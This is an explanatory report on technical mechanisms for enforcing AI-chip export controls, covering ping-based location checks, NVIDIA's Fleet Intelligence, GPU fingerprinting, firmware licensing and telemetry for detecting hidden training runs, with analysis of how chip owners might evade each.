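In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. CSET judged each method by its accuracy, its security, whether a regulator could repeat it, and whether outsiders could verify the result. Feldgoise described the candidates in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*: visits by inspectors, chips that owners mail in, inspections by video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation.

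Only pings and inspector visits passed. The others all failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Satellite positioning, for example, can be accurate to a few metres outdoors, but IAPS says equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal. The real signal also often doesn't reach inside a data centre.

CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what pings and inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result is fairly strong because it holds across all the assumptions the researchers tried, but it depends on the model, since no regulator has run a large ping system against real smugglers. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, when it estimated that a software-only system would cost less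 than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

CSET recommends a central ping system, with a small number of inspections to follow up on suspicious results. One organisation would keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales. This could be the chip designers, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. At first, though, CSET would let companies choose their own methods, so that industry can test them before BIS decides whether to require a particular one.

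The limitations are serious. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure for accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, before allowing any time for signing. Even this accuracy would not reliably distinguish between two data centres in the same city. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, so a company in China could rent a GPU in Malaysia without affecting the result. Voltgrid News adds that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location.

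CSET still expects location checks to help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, so catching even a modest share of them could matter.

### Running the check on an existing GPU

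An H100 already has most of the necessary parts, including a unique key and the ability to sign a nonce. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, the Heritage Foundation reports demonstrations of timing-based location checks on H100s and expects such systems to use the GPU's existing attestation. James Petrie, a compute security specialist and former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA would need only a firmware update to let GPUs communicate with landmarks, and that this probably wouldn't take much work. US Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA privately told him much the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

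A working demonstration is good evidence that the method is possible, but using it on every H100 would be harder. NVIDIA's current software can attest a Hopper GPU only in confidential mode, so an owner would have to keep the GPU in that mode or reset it for each check.

The GPU also has no direct route to the internet. GSP, the processor that probably signs attestation reports on Hopper, communicates only with the driver. A nonce therefore has to pass through the server's network card, main processor and driver, and the signature returns the same way. All of this equipment belongs to the owner, who can delay or block the messages.

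A security processor with its own networking software could shorten the route. An engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one that can check its distance from trusted servers while booting. Such a processor could stop a chip from starting in the wrong region.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service it introduced in 2025, can verify the location of GPUs. The operator installs a read-only program, called an agent, on each server to collect data on power, temperature, errors, network connections and how busy the GPUs are, and send it to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects.

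The agent also requests the daily attestations, which cover only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs that are not in confidential mode. For an H100, the tool can show what the server's software reports about the GPU, but the owner controls that software and could make it give a false identity.

NVIDIA's announcement and documentation overview do not explain how the tool finds a GPU's location. The overview mentions inventory, integrity and health monitoring. The tool can group servers by the site where the operator enrolled them, which may mean that the operator states the location. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the tool also uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

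If NVIDIA times the agent's replies, it learns the maximum distance to the machine running the agent. Attestation is a separate check that identifies a GPU. An owner could perhaps pass both checks by running the agent in Malaysia and having it forward the attestation request to a GPU in China. To prevent this, NVIDIA would have to time the GPU's own signed reply. The public descriptions don't show whether it does.

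On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and NVIDIA said that customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers an earlier report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners.

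Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start, which chips it will cover, or what will happen to companies that refuse. The 100,000 GPUs are fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers took to China in two years, according to the estimate Tavenner cites. Operators who installed the tool voluntarily probably do not have the smuggled chips, so the requirement matters more than the current total.

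NVIDIA has influence over companies that want to buy more GPUs. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with an office in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the Fleet Intelligence tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Approval is valuable because new US rules require export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. A smuggler who already has the chips has no such reason to run the tool.

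The arrangement also differs from CSET's preferred design, which uses a certified third party to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA both sells the GPUs and runs the service that checks on its customers.

### If the owner extracts the key

Every version of the signed ping works only if the key cannot leave the chip. If the smuggler in the earlier example extracted the key and copied it to the computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer could sign each nonce immediately. The landmark would receive a valid signature after a short delay, so the GPU would appear never to have moved.

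*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) argues that an owner with physical access might extract the key with a focused ion beam, which can cut and alter tiny circuits, or a laser scanning microscope. It proposes identifying the GPU by very slight differences in circuit speed, which arise during manufacture even between GPUs of the same model.

Their method turns these differences into a fingerprint. An H200 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, which are groups of arithmetic units that work in parallel. A small program runs on all of them, and each races to add 1 to the same counter. The program records the counter's value at each one's turn, which shows the order in which they arrived. It repeats this over many rounds, and the full list of values is the fingerprint.

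A fixed fingerprint would be easy to copy, so the program starts from a seed, a number the landmark chooses. The seed determines which part of each multiprocessor is used in each round and how long it waits first. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would run the program with many secret seeds and record the fingerprints. The landmark would later send one of these seeds, time the reply, and compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one. It would use each seed only once.

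Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200s, for a total of 480 runs. They compared two fingerprints by adding up the differences between their corresponding numbers. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and the other two as tests. The closest recorded fingerprint came from the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two test runs, they identified the correct GPU every time. A further test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

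This is promising for a first test, especially because the program needs no new hardware and works on a Hopper GPU. But picking the right GPU out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of a million. The researchers did not establish whether a fingerprint stays the same as a GPU ages, moves to another building or runs at a different temperature. They also did not test whether an attacker could predict the result with a model of the chip.

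Timing is probably the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the network delay. An owner who made the program 1% faster, perhaps by raising the GPU's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km. That is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Limiting the error to 100 km would require knowing the fastest possible running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might speed up the program. They suggest developing many different programs, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all.

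Recording the fingerprints also takes time. One check a day for five years would need 1,826 seeds. Each seed needs eight runs of 2.9 seconds, so the manufacturer would have to run every GPU for almost 12 hours before selling it. For GPUs already in use, somebody would first have to visit the data centre to record the fingerprints.

### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay use a different physical fingerprint. Their program measures how many clock cycles each multiprocessor needs to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. The resulting map depends on the chip's layout and on small manufacturing differences. The program summarises these measurements and the network timings in a "topology certificate", which anyone can check without a GPU of their own.

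The method is designed for a customer who rents a GPU and suspects that the provider has supplied a different one. The customer needs no special access to the machine and no key from NVIDIA. The researchers tested it on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000.

The map barely changed during six hours of heavy work on the RTX 5090. The program took 358 snapshots, and the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles. The maps also differed by type of GPU, so a provider could not easily pass off a V100 as a B200. The V100's memory behaved as a single unit, while the H200's multiprocessors fell into two groups of 66 and the B200's into two groups of 74. Each B200 group was on one of the two pieces of silicon that make up the chip, and reading from the other piece took about 30 extra cycles.

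The evidence that the map can identify an individual chip is weaker. The program distinguished the RTX 5090 from the RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products with different numbers of multiprocessors. A regulator would need to tell one B200 from another. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research that distinguished GPUs of the same model. Tee and Happel's test on 24 H200s is more relevant, although it used a different fingerprint.

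Alpay and Alpay do not show experimentally that the fingerprint prevents a relay, though they argue that it does because a computer near the landmark could not reproduce the registered GPU's map. The timed network replies came from an open connection on the server, while the GPU produced its map separately, and each full snapshot of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds. A computer at the claimed location could have answered the timing requests and passed the GPU program to a machine in another country. Putting both results in one certificate shows that nobody changed them afterwards, but not that they came from the same place.

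To close this gap, the landmark would have to time the fingerprint itself, but a program that runs for 2.5 seconds has the same problem as Tee and Happel's. Alpay and Alpay consider confidential-computing attestation stronger than their own method where a GPU supports it, and say an owner can defeat their method by cutting the power or refusing to run the program.

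## Could a firmware update make chips stop without a licence?

A location check can show that a GPU has probably left its registered country, but it doesn't stop the GPU from working. A regulator would need a licensing system to do that, and adding one to existing GPUs through a firmware update would be much faster than building it into new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the most detailed public design for such an update. Researchers call the method offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without an internet connection.

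The design is only a proposal. Petrie guessed that a manufacturer could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, but chip makers don't publish the details needed for a better estimate.

### From boot to halt

A licence in this design is a small file with three fields:

- the number of clock cycles it allows (a clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step)
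- the device ID of the one chip that may use it
- a licence ID, which is higher for each new licence

The authoriser signs the file, and the chip's signed firmware contains the matching public key, which the owner cannot change.

After secure boot, the chip follows these steps:

1. It looks for a licence in its permanent memory.
2. It checks the authoriser's signature, and that the device ID is its own. The licence ID must be higher than that of any licence it has already used, and the allowance must make sense (a negative number would fail).
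3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message and does no computing until the owner supplies a valid one.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. O'Gara and colleagues list energy among the alternatives. It would distinguish better between heavy and light use, but Petrie aimed only to turn chips on or off. AI chips also tend to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with one.

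### How long a licence lasts

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

An owner who slowed the chip to 1.2 GHz would get 9.6 days, but no more cycles.

Recording used licences is harder than counting cycles, because the owner could restore an old copy of any record in ordinary flash memory. Petrie therefore suggests burning spare fuses, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. Each new licence has to burn at least one fuse, however cleverly the chip encodes the number, so 100 spare fuses allow at most 100 licences. For a chip to last five years, each licence must cover

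5 × 365 days ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days,

or about 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles at 1.7 GHz. With the sample licence of 6.8 days, the fuses would run out in less than two years. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a later paper by the same researcher, puts the need for daily licences over five years at about 2,000 bits. It also warns that an owner might be able to interfere with the voltage supply that burns them, so the chip should confirm that it has recorded a licence before it starts work.

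The 18-day figure assumes that the chip never loses power. In Petrie's design, a power cut erases the rest of the current allowance, and the chip needs a new licence when it restarts. If an owner switched a GPU off for maintenance every 30 days, the GPU would use up one 18-day licence and lose the rest of a second, so it would burn two fuses every 30 days, or about 122 in five years. A cloud company could run out of fuses much sooner, because it resets a GPU in confidential mode whenever the tenant changes, and a reset might clear the meter just as a power cut does.

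Longer licences save fuses but slow the authoriser's response to an emergency. With 18-day licences, some chips would keep running for up to 18 days after the authoriser stopped issuing licences, and longer if their owners had saved some. Petrie suggests that the authoriser could issue more licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a clock that keeps the real date, so that unused licences expire. Owners would then have a reason to tamper with the clock, and it would need power even while the chip was switched off.

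### Fresh approval at each start

Petrie also describes a version for chips with no secure memory to spare. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce. The owner sends the request to the authoriser, which signs and returns it. The chip can then perform a set number of operations before it needs another approval.

The chip can forget the nonce when the power goes off, so it burns no fuses. With 128-bit numbers, accidental repetition isn't a realistic concern. If a chip had requested approval every day for five years, the chance that its next number matched any earlier one would be about

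1,825 ÷ 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>−36</sup>.

The random number generator would have to resist tampering, because an owner who could make it repeat a number could reuse the licence for that number. This version also makes it hard to stockpile licences, since nobody can sign a number that the chip has not yet generated.

The drawback is that every restart depends on the authoriser. If a power cut hit a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, it would need 100,000 signed replies before all of them could work again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes handling network failures with licences that last for days and other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site. A long licence helps a chip that is already running, but not one that has lost its allowance in a power cut. The authoriser's service would therefore need to be about as reliable as the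 data centres it licensed, and sites with no internet connection would need a courier or a trusted signing device on the premises.

The authoriser's private key is another point of failure in both versions. A thief who had it could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. If the authoriser lost its key, the manufacturer could issue firmware that accepts a new one. The manufacturer could do the same after a theft, but owners with forged licences would have a reason not to install the update.

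### The search for a prototype

Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated offline licensing on a data-centre GPU. In April 2026, Ansari cited earlier research that found no functional prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says only that firmware requiring occasional authorisation "may be possible" on existing accelerators.

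Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for work on several such mechanisms. It sought prototypes of Petrie's and RAND's licensing designs, preferably on current NVIDIA hardware, and listed as an open question whether leading NVIDIA GPUs could support these designs. Longview evidently did not know of a prototype that settled the question, though manufacturers may have done private work.

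The closest publicly described system that has been built is a gate for a much smaller chip. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The gate controlled the only route by which the processor could send jobs to the FPGA's matrix-multiplication accelerator. A separate authority encrypted each approved job with a sequence number. The gate checked the whole job before releasing any of it, and accepted each sequence number only once. In tests with a language model, it released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. The check added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

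El-Hadedy's test is good evidence that a small circuit can enforce permissions against the software that operates an accelerator. Like usage control, it treats the operator's own software as hostile. However, the gate is a circuit that El-Hadedy added, not firmware on an existing security processor, and the work excludes physical attacks. A reset also clears the gate's key and its record of used approvals, so someone trustworthy has to control resets, but a GPU's owner can reset it at any time.

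WADJET approves individual jobs instead of a period of use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this workload approval and describes it as a finer-grained version of an operating licence. It estimates that workload approval would take two to five years to develop, and says a robust version could be very difficult to achieve on existing hardware.

### What the H100 already has

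Petrie named three features that a chip needs for offline licensing: firmware verification, rollback protection, and permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change. Based on NVIDIA's product brief, Petrie concluded that the H100 NVL, a version of the H100, appears to have all three. Public documents support part of this conclusion, but a working licence system needs more than these features.

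| Requirement | Public evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|
| Signature check on firmware | Documented |
| Rollback protection | Documented |
| Unique device ID | Documented |
| Spare secure storage for used licences | Amount unknown |
| Cycle counter that the owner cannot reset | Not documented |
| Halt that the owner cannot bypass | Not documented |

The product brief lists "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Petrie reasons that rollback protection requires secure memory, because the chip has to store the lowest firmware version it will accept. That inference is sound, but the brief attributes these features to the CEC, the separate root-of-trust chip on the board. If the secure memory is in the CEC, the GPU would have to record each licence over a connection that the owner can access. The GPU probably has some fuses of its own for recording firmware versions, but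 NVIDIA hasn't said how many are free, and Petrie acknowledges that the spare capacity is unknown. The variant of the scheme that requires fresh approval at each start would avoid this problem.

The counter may also be unreliable. Ansari considers the existing performance counters the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because firmware interfaces give access to them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. New firmware could perhaps keep its own count, but it would still need a source of clock ticks that neither the driver nor a user's program could stop or reset. Checking several clocks against each other would help only if the owner couldn't control all of them.

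The largest gap is probably how the firmware would halt the chip. GPUs already slow down automatically when they get too hot, but NVIDIA's public documents don't establish whether licensing firmware could operate this mechanism, or whether an owner could disconnect it. Petrie covers the second possibility in one of the shortest parts of the design, and says that the defences depend on the implementation.

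NVIDIA might be able to make FSP accept only GSP firmware that contains the licence check, and have GSP enforce the licence while the GPU runs. But programs can normally send calculations to the GPU without GSP approving each one, so GSP would have to stop the queues of waiting work or reduce the clock speed. Petrie recommends tying the usage check to an operation that the chip must perform often and that is hard to disable. NVIDIA's engineers could say whether the H100 has such an operation.

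*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that other companies make some of the components around an accelerator, with their own firmware. Another supplier could therefore introduce a control without NVIDIA, for example in a network card. The card could cut a GPU off from the rest of the cluster, but it couldn't stop calculations inside the GPU, and an owner could try to replace the card.

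The H100 is therefore a plausible candidate for a firmware licence, but the evidence does not show that an update alone would be enough. Even a complete version would be vulnerable to physical attacks, though Petrie expected these to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### GPUs already sold

For new GPUs, NVIDIA could install the licensing firmware at the factory and burn the fuses that block older versions, so buyers would never have a version without the check. A GPU already in a data centre will keep accepting its old firmware until somebody installs the new version and raises the minimum version the GPU accepts. Its owner would be installing an update whose main effect is to let someone else turn the GPU off.

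Petrie suggests several ways to persuade owners:

- A government could require the update by law.
- The US Commerce Department could make it a condition for keeping the "presumption of approval" that makes future chip purchases easier.
- The manufacturer could make the warranty depend on it.

These would probably work on a large cloud company that keeps buying GPUs. NVIDIA has already used this kind of influence to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 require an export licence to ship advanced accelerators to any data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. These rules give the government influence too, because it could in principle attach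 a firmware condition to the licences.

But reporting a GPU's location is a much smaller concession than letting someone turn it off. When NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it stressed that its GPUs had no "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

Smugglers could ignore all these pressures, so an update would do almost nothing about chips that have already been diverted. It could still prevent later diversion. If an honest owner installed the firmware in 2027 and a thief stole the GPU in 2028, the GPU would stop working when its licence ran out.

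The authoriser would also need evidence that an owner had updated the firmware. Petrie proposes an attestation that includes the lowest firmware version the chip will accept, because a chip that has loaded the new firmware could still go back to the old one. Collecting this attestation from an H100 would require confidential mode.

Refusing updates might become harder over time. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, and new AI software often needs a recent driver, so an owner who kept the old version would gradually lose access to new features. An owner whose programs rarely changed could accept that for years, perhaps until the GPU was no longer worth running.

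Once owners had installed the licensing firmware, their chips would be easier to keep up to date. If NVIDIA found a flaw in the firmware, the authoriser could refuse each chip new licences until its owner installed the fix. This would fail if the flaw let a chip run without a licence. Petrie warns that attackers could exploit a single vulnerable release indefinitely on chips that never received a newer one.

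### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

NVIDIA has tried to restrict what owners do with its GPUs before. In early 2021, gamers struggled to find graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for computing work that secured its network. In February, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The company said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware on the board would stop people from removing the limiter. NVIDIA extended it to new versions of several other cards that May, but did not apply it to cards already sold.

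The limiter first failed within weeks, when NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver in March 2021 that removed it from the RTX 3060 in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. In May 2022, developers of mining software announced that they had restored full mining speed on the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which left the limiter with little purpose, and NVIDIA's later drivers reportedly removed it.

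Longview Philanthropy cites the limiter as an example of a rule that standard hardware security can enforce, but the limiter's history is less encouraging. The people who defeated it wanted to earn somewhat more from cards that cost a few hundred dollars, whereas an owner of thousands of unlicensed H100s would have far more to gain. The accidental release is especially relevant because licensing would fail in the same way if NVIDIA ever signed and released firmware without the check. Rollback protection would not block that version if its version number were high enough.

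Petrie argues that offline licensing would probably be simpler than the limiter because the firmware wouldn't need to distinguish between kinds of work. A licence check applies to everything the chip does, so an owner couldn't avoid it by disguising forbidden work. Offline licensing would still depend on the halt, and on NVIDIA never releasing signed software that bypasses it.

### Licences that customers pay for

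Intel On Demand works more like offline licensing. Intel launched it in January 2023 with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could buy a processor with some features turned off, such as circuits that speed up compression or encryption, and pay to activate them later. Intel supplied a signed file for that particular processor, and software on the server wrote it to permanent memory inside the chip. The processor checked the signature, and the feature became fully available after the server was switched off and on again.

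Intel therefore sold a processor that could verify a signed licence, store it and change its own behaviour. But Intel designed that processor with licensing in mind, while Petrie's proposal must rely on whatever secure storage and controls an existing GPU has. Activation also only added optional features to a working processor, so the system never had to stop an unlicensed one from running. Intel appears to have phased out the programme in 2025. We can infer little about its security from this, because customers disliked the idea of paying extra for circuits they had already bought.

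NVIDIA's licensing for virtual GPUs comes closer to taking performance away. A virtual GPU is a share of a physical GPU that a virtual machine can use as if it were its own GPU. NVIDIA began charging separately for its virtual GPU software in 2015 and still sells it. The virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server for a limited time, by default a day, and renews it while running. If the machine can't get a licence, the virtual GPU works normally at first. The software then reduces the virtual GPU's performance and eventually prevents it from running computing programs, until the machine gets a licence.

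NVIDIA uses a similar arrangement for AI Enterprise, its business AI software, which it licenses per GPU. VMware describes two kinds of licence server, one that NVIDIA hosts and the Delegated License Service, which customers can run on their own premises. An authoriser could also use local servers for data centres without an internet connection, although the owner of each server might try to misuse the licences stored on it.

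Virtual GPU licensing shows that large data centres can tolerate licences that need frequent renewal, but it is much weaker evidence that a licence can restrain a GPU's owner. NVIDIA's software enforces the limit on the virtual GPU, and an owner can legally avoid it by using the physical GPU directly with an ordinary driver. Hobbyists have also used virtual GPUs without paying for a licence. NVIDIA can probably accept this, because most of its revenue from the software comes from companies that want support and have contracts to honour.

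The initial period of normal performance helps an honest customer whose licence server has failed. An authoriser might want to copy this grace period so that a network fault didn't immediately stop a data centre. But if the grace period began again whenever the chip lost power, an owner could restart the chip every few hours and never need a licence. To prevent this, the chip would have to record that it had used its grace period, which again requires secure storage that the H100 may not have to spare.

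## Can existing modules measure or check what a chip computes?

A licence that expires after a set amount of computation needs a trustworthy count of the chip's work, and the H100 has no documented counter that its owner cannot reset. A regulator might also want to know what the work was for. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A perfect counter could show that a group of chips had done that many operations, but checking whether they were used to train such a model would need different evidence.

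### What current GPUs count

According to Ansari, the H100 has performance counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and the connection to the server. Programmers normally read the detailed ones with a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. Profilers slow programs down far too much for constant use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that an earlier monitoring system, which used NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler, added 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

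The same paper uses nine cheaper readings, which every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 can supply once a second without measurable slowdown:

- how busy the GPU and its memory are (two readings)
- the amount of memory in use
- power and temperature (two readings)
- the clock speeds of the arithmetic units and the memory (two readings)
- traffic to and from the server (two readings)

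None of these counts arithmetic, so a GPU can appear fully busy while doing little work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that earlier tests sometimes left a GPU showing 100% utilisation but working more slowly than usual.

Clock speed is also a poor measure of how much a chip computes. An A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations a second in one common number format and 624 trillion in another, so a licence for a fixed number of clock cycles would allow 32 times as much arithmetic in the second format.

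Every operation uses energy, so a power record gives some evidence of how much a chip computes. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on A100s and calculated how much hidden work a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared number format. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. The limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times that capacity only when the verifier had extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions. These figures assume a perfect meter outside the chip, so a GPU's own power reading would do no better.

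A regulator would also have to rely on the owner's software to read the counters. The server reads them through NVIDIA's driver, and its remote-maintenance computer can read some of them too. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters. An owner could also edit the numbers after the driver returns them, without touching the GPU. Preventing this would require a tamper-resistant way to read the counters and attested firmware for monitoring, and Kimpson and colleagues say neither exists yet.

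### The conflict with confidential mode

NVIDIA disables all performance counters when confidential mode is fully on, because they can leak secrets, so the mode can't be used to protect counter readings from the chip's owner. The pattern of memory accesses in each step of a calculation, for example, can reveal the size and order of a model's layers. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research that used a program sharing a GPU with a model to infer the model's structure from counters and timing.

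NVIDIA's DevTools mode restores the counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a regulator cannot get detailed counts and a valid attestation from an existing GPU at the same time.

Asad and Grunseid found that in confidential mode, NVIDIA's tracing tools also stopped recording GPU activity and its event timers could return negative durations. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the maintenance computer can see only anonymous information about the card's health. Some coarse readings still seem to be available, since Asad and Grunseid report utilisation and power for GPUs in this mode.

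### Could a security processor release only a total?

Most of the information leak comes from fine detail. Nine readings a second produce 777,600 numbers a day, which could reveal far more about a program than one daily total would. A security processor might be able to read the detailed counters inside the GPU, add them up, and release only a signed total. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a secure enclave collects the measurements.

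On Hopper, GSP is the most likely place for this, because it manages the GPU and probably signs its attestation reports. NVIDIA would have to write the firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that DevTools mode unblocks the counters while keeping the encrypted data paths running, so the hardware can apparently do both at once. NVIDIA hasn't explained whether full confidential mode stops the counters or only blocks access to them.

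The H100 may have no secure storage to spare for the total, so a reset could erase it. The regulator could instead collect a signed total every hour and assume full use for any hour without one. That would need a reliable connection, and hourly totals would reveal more about a customer's work than daily ones.

### Recognising training from its traces

An observer may be able to guess what kind of program is running without seeing the program itself. Large training runs tend to use many chips at a steady, high speed and exchange data in regular patterns. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody was trying to disguise the workloads.

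A workload classifier's accuracy can fall sharply when an operator disguises the workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reviews a classifier by Rahman and Tajdari that reached 98% accuracy using readings from nine types of GPU. Its detection rate fell to 43% against one disguise, in which an operator mixed a light form of training with other activity, knowing how the classifier worked.

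Kimpson took the reverse approach, using a detector that learned only what declared work looked like and flagged everything else. A probe clamped to the power supply of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, running a model or training one. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

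The results are impressive, but the model was small and the test covered only one GPU. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one disguised run. The probe bypasses the owner's software because the verifier controls it, but it is extra equipment that someone has to install and guard, not a module already in the GPU.

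### Testing a GPU with timed puzzles

Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. A remote computer sends the GPU a task with a known difficulty, checks the answer and times it. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. They built four such probes:

| Probe | Task | What it mainly occupies |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until a hash falls below a target | Parallel processing and memory |
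| Delay function | Square large numbers repeatedly, in order | General arithmetic units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply two large matrices | Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic |
| Memory test | Hash data that should be in the GPU's memory | GPU memory |

In the proof-of-work probe, if each try succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* tries on average. Response times vary widely by chance, so the remote computer has to average the times of many answers. The delay function's times vary much less because the GPU cannot skip any steps.

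The remote computer can check the answer to the matrix puzzle without repeating the full multiplication. If the GPU returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*, the remote computer picks a random vector *r* and checks that *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, each check takes about 6*n*<sup>2</sup> operations, against 2*n*<sup>3</sup> for the full multiplication. The researchers used *n* = 32,768 and five rounds of checking, which together take about 2,200 times fewer operations than repeating the multiplication. With vectors of random zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes all five rounds with a probability of at most 1/32.

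In tests, the probes ran on an older T4 GPU and an H100 while language models ran on the same chips. Larger models generally delayed the probes' answers more. Proof of work, the delay function and the matrix puzzle run continuously, so they used noticeably more power and slowed the models.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers filled 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data and sent challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes. Across 550 tests, answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's memory instead of the GPU's. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the test data out of the GPU, which caused a detectable delay. The test had almost no effect on power or speed.

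However, the test data take up three quarters of the H100's 80 GB of memory, leaving only 20 GB for legitimate work. The test might suit a GPU that is supposed to be idle or to run only small models, but it could not meter one in full use. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate how often any of the probes would miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

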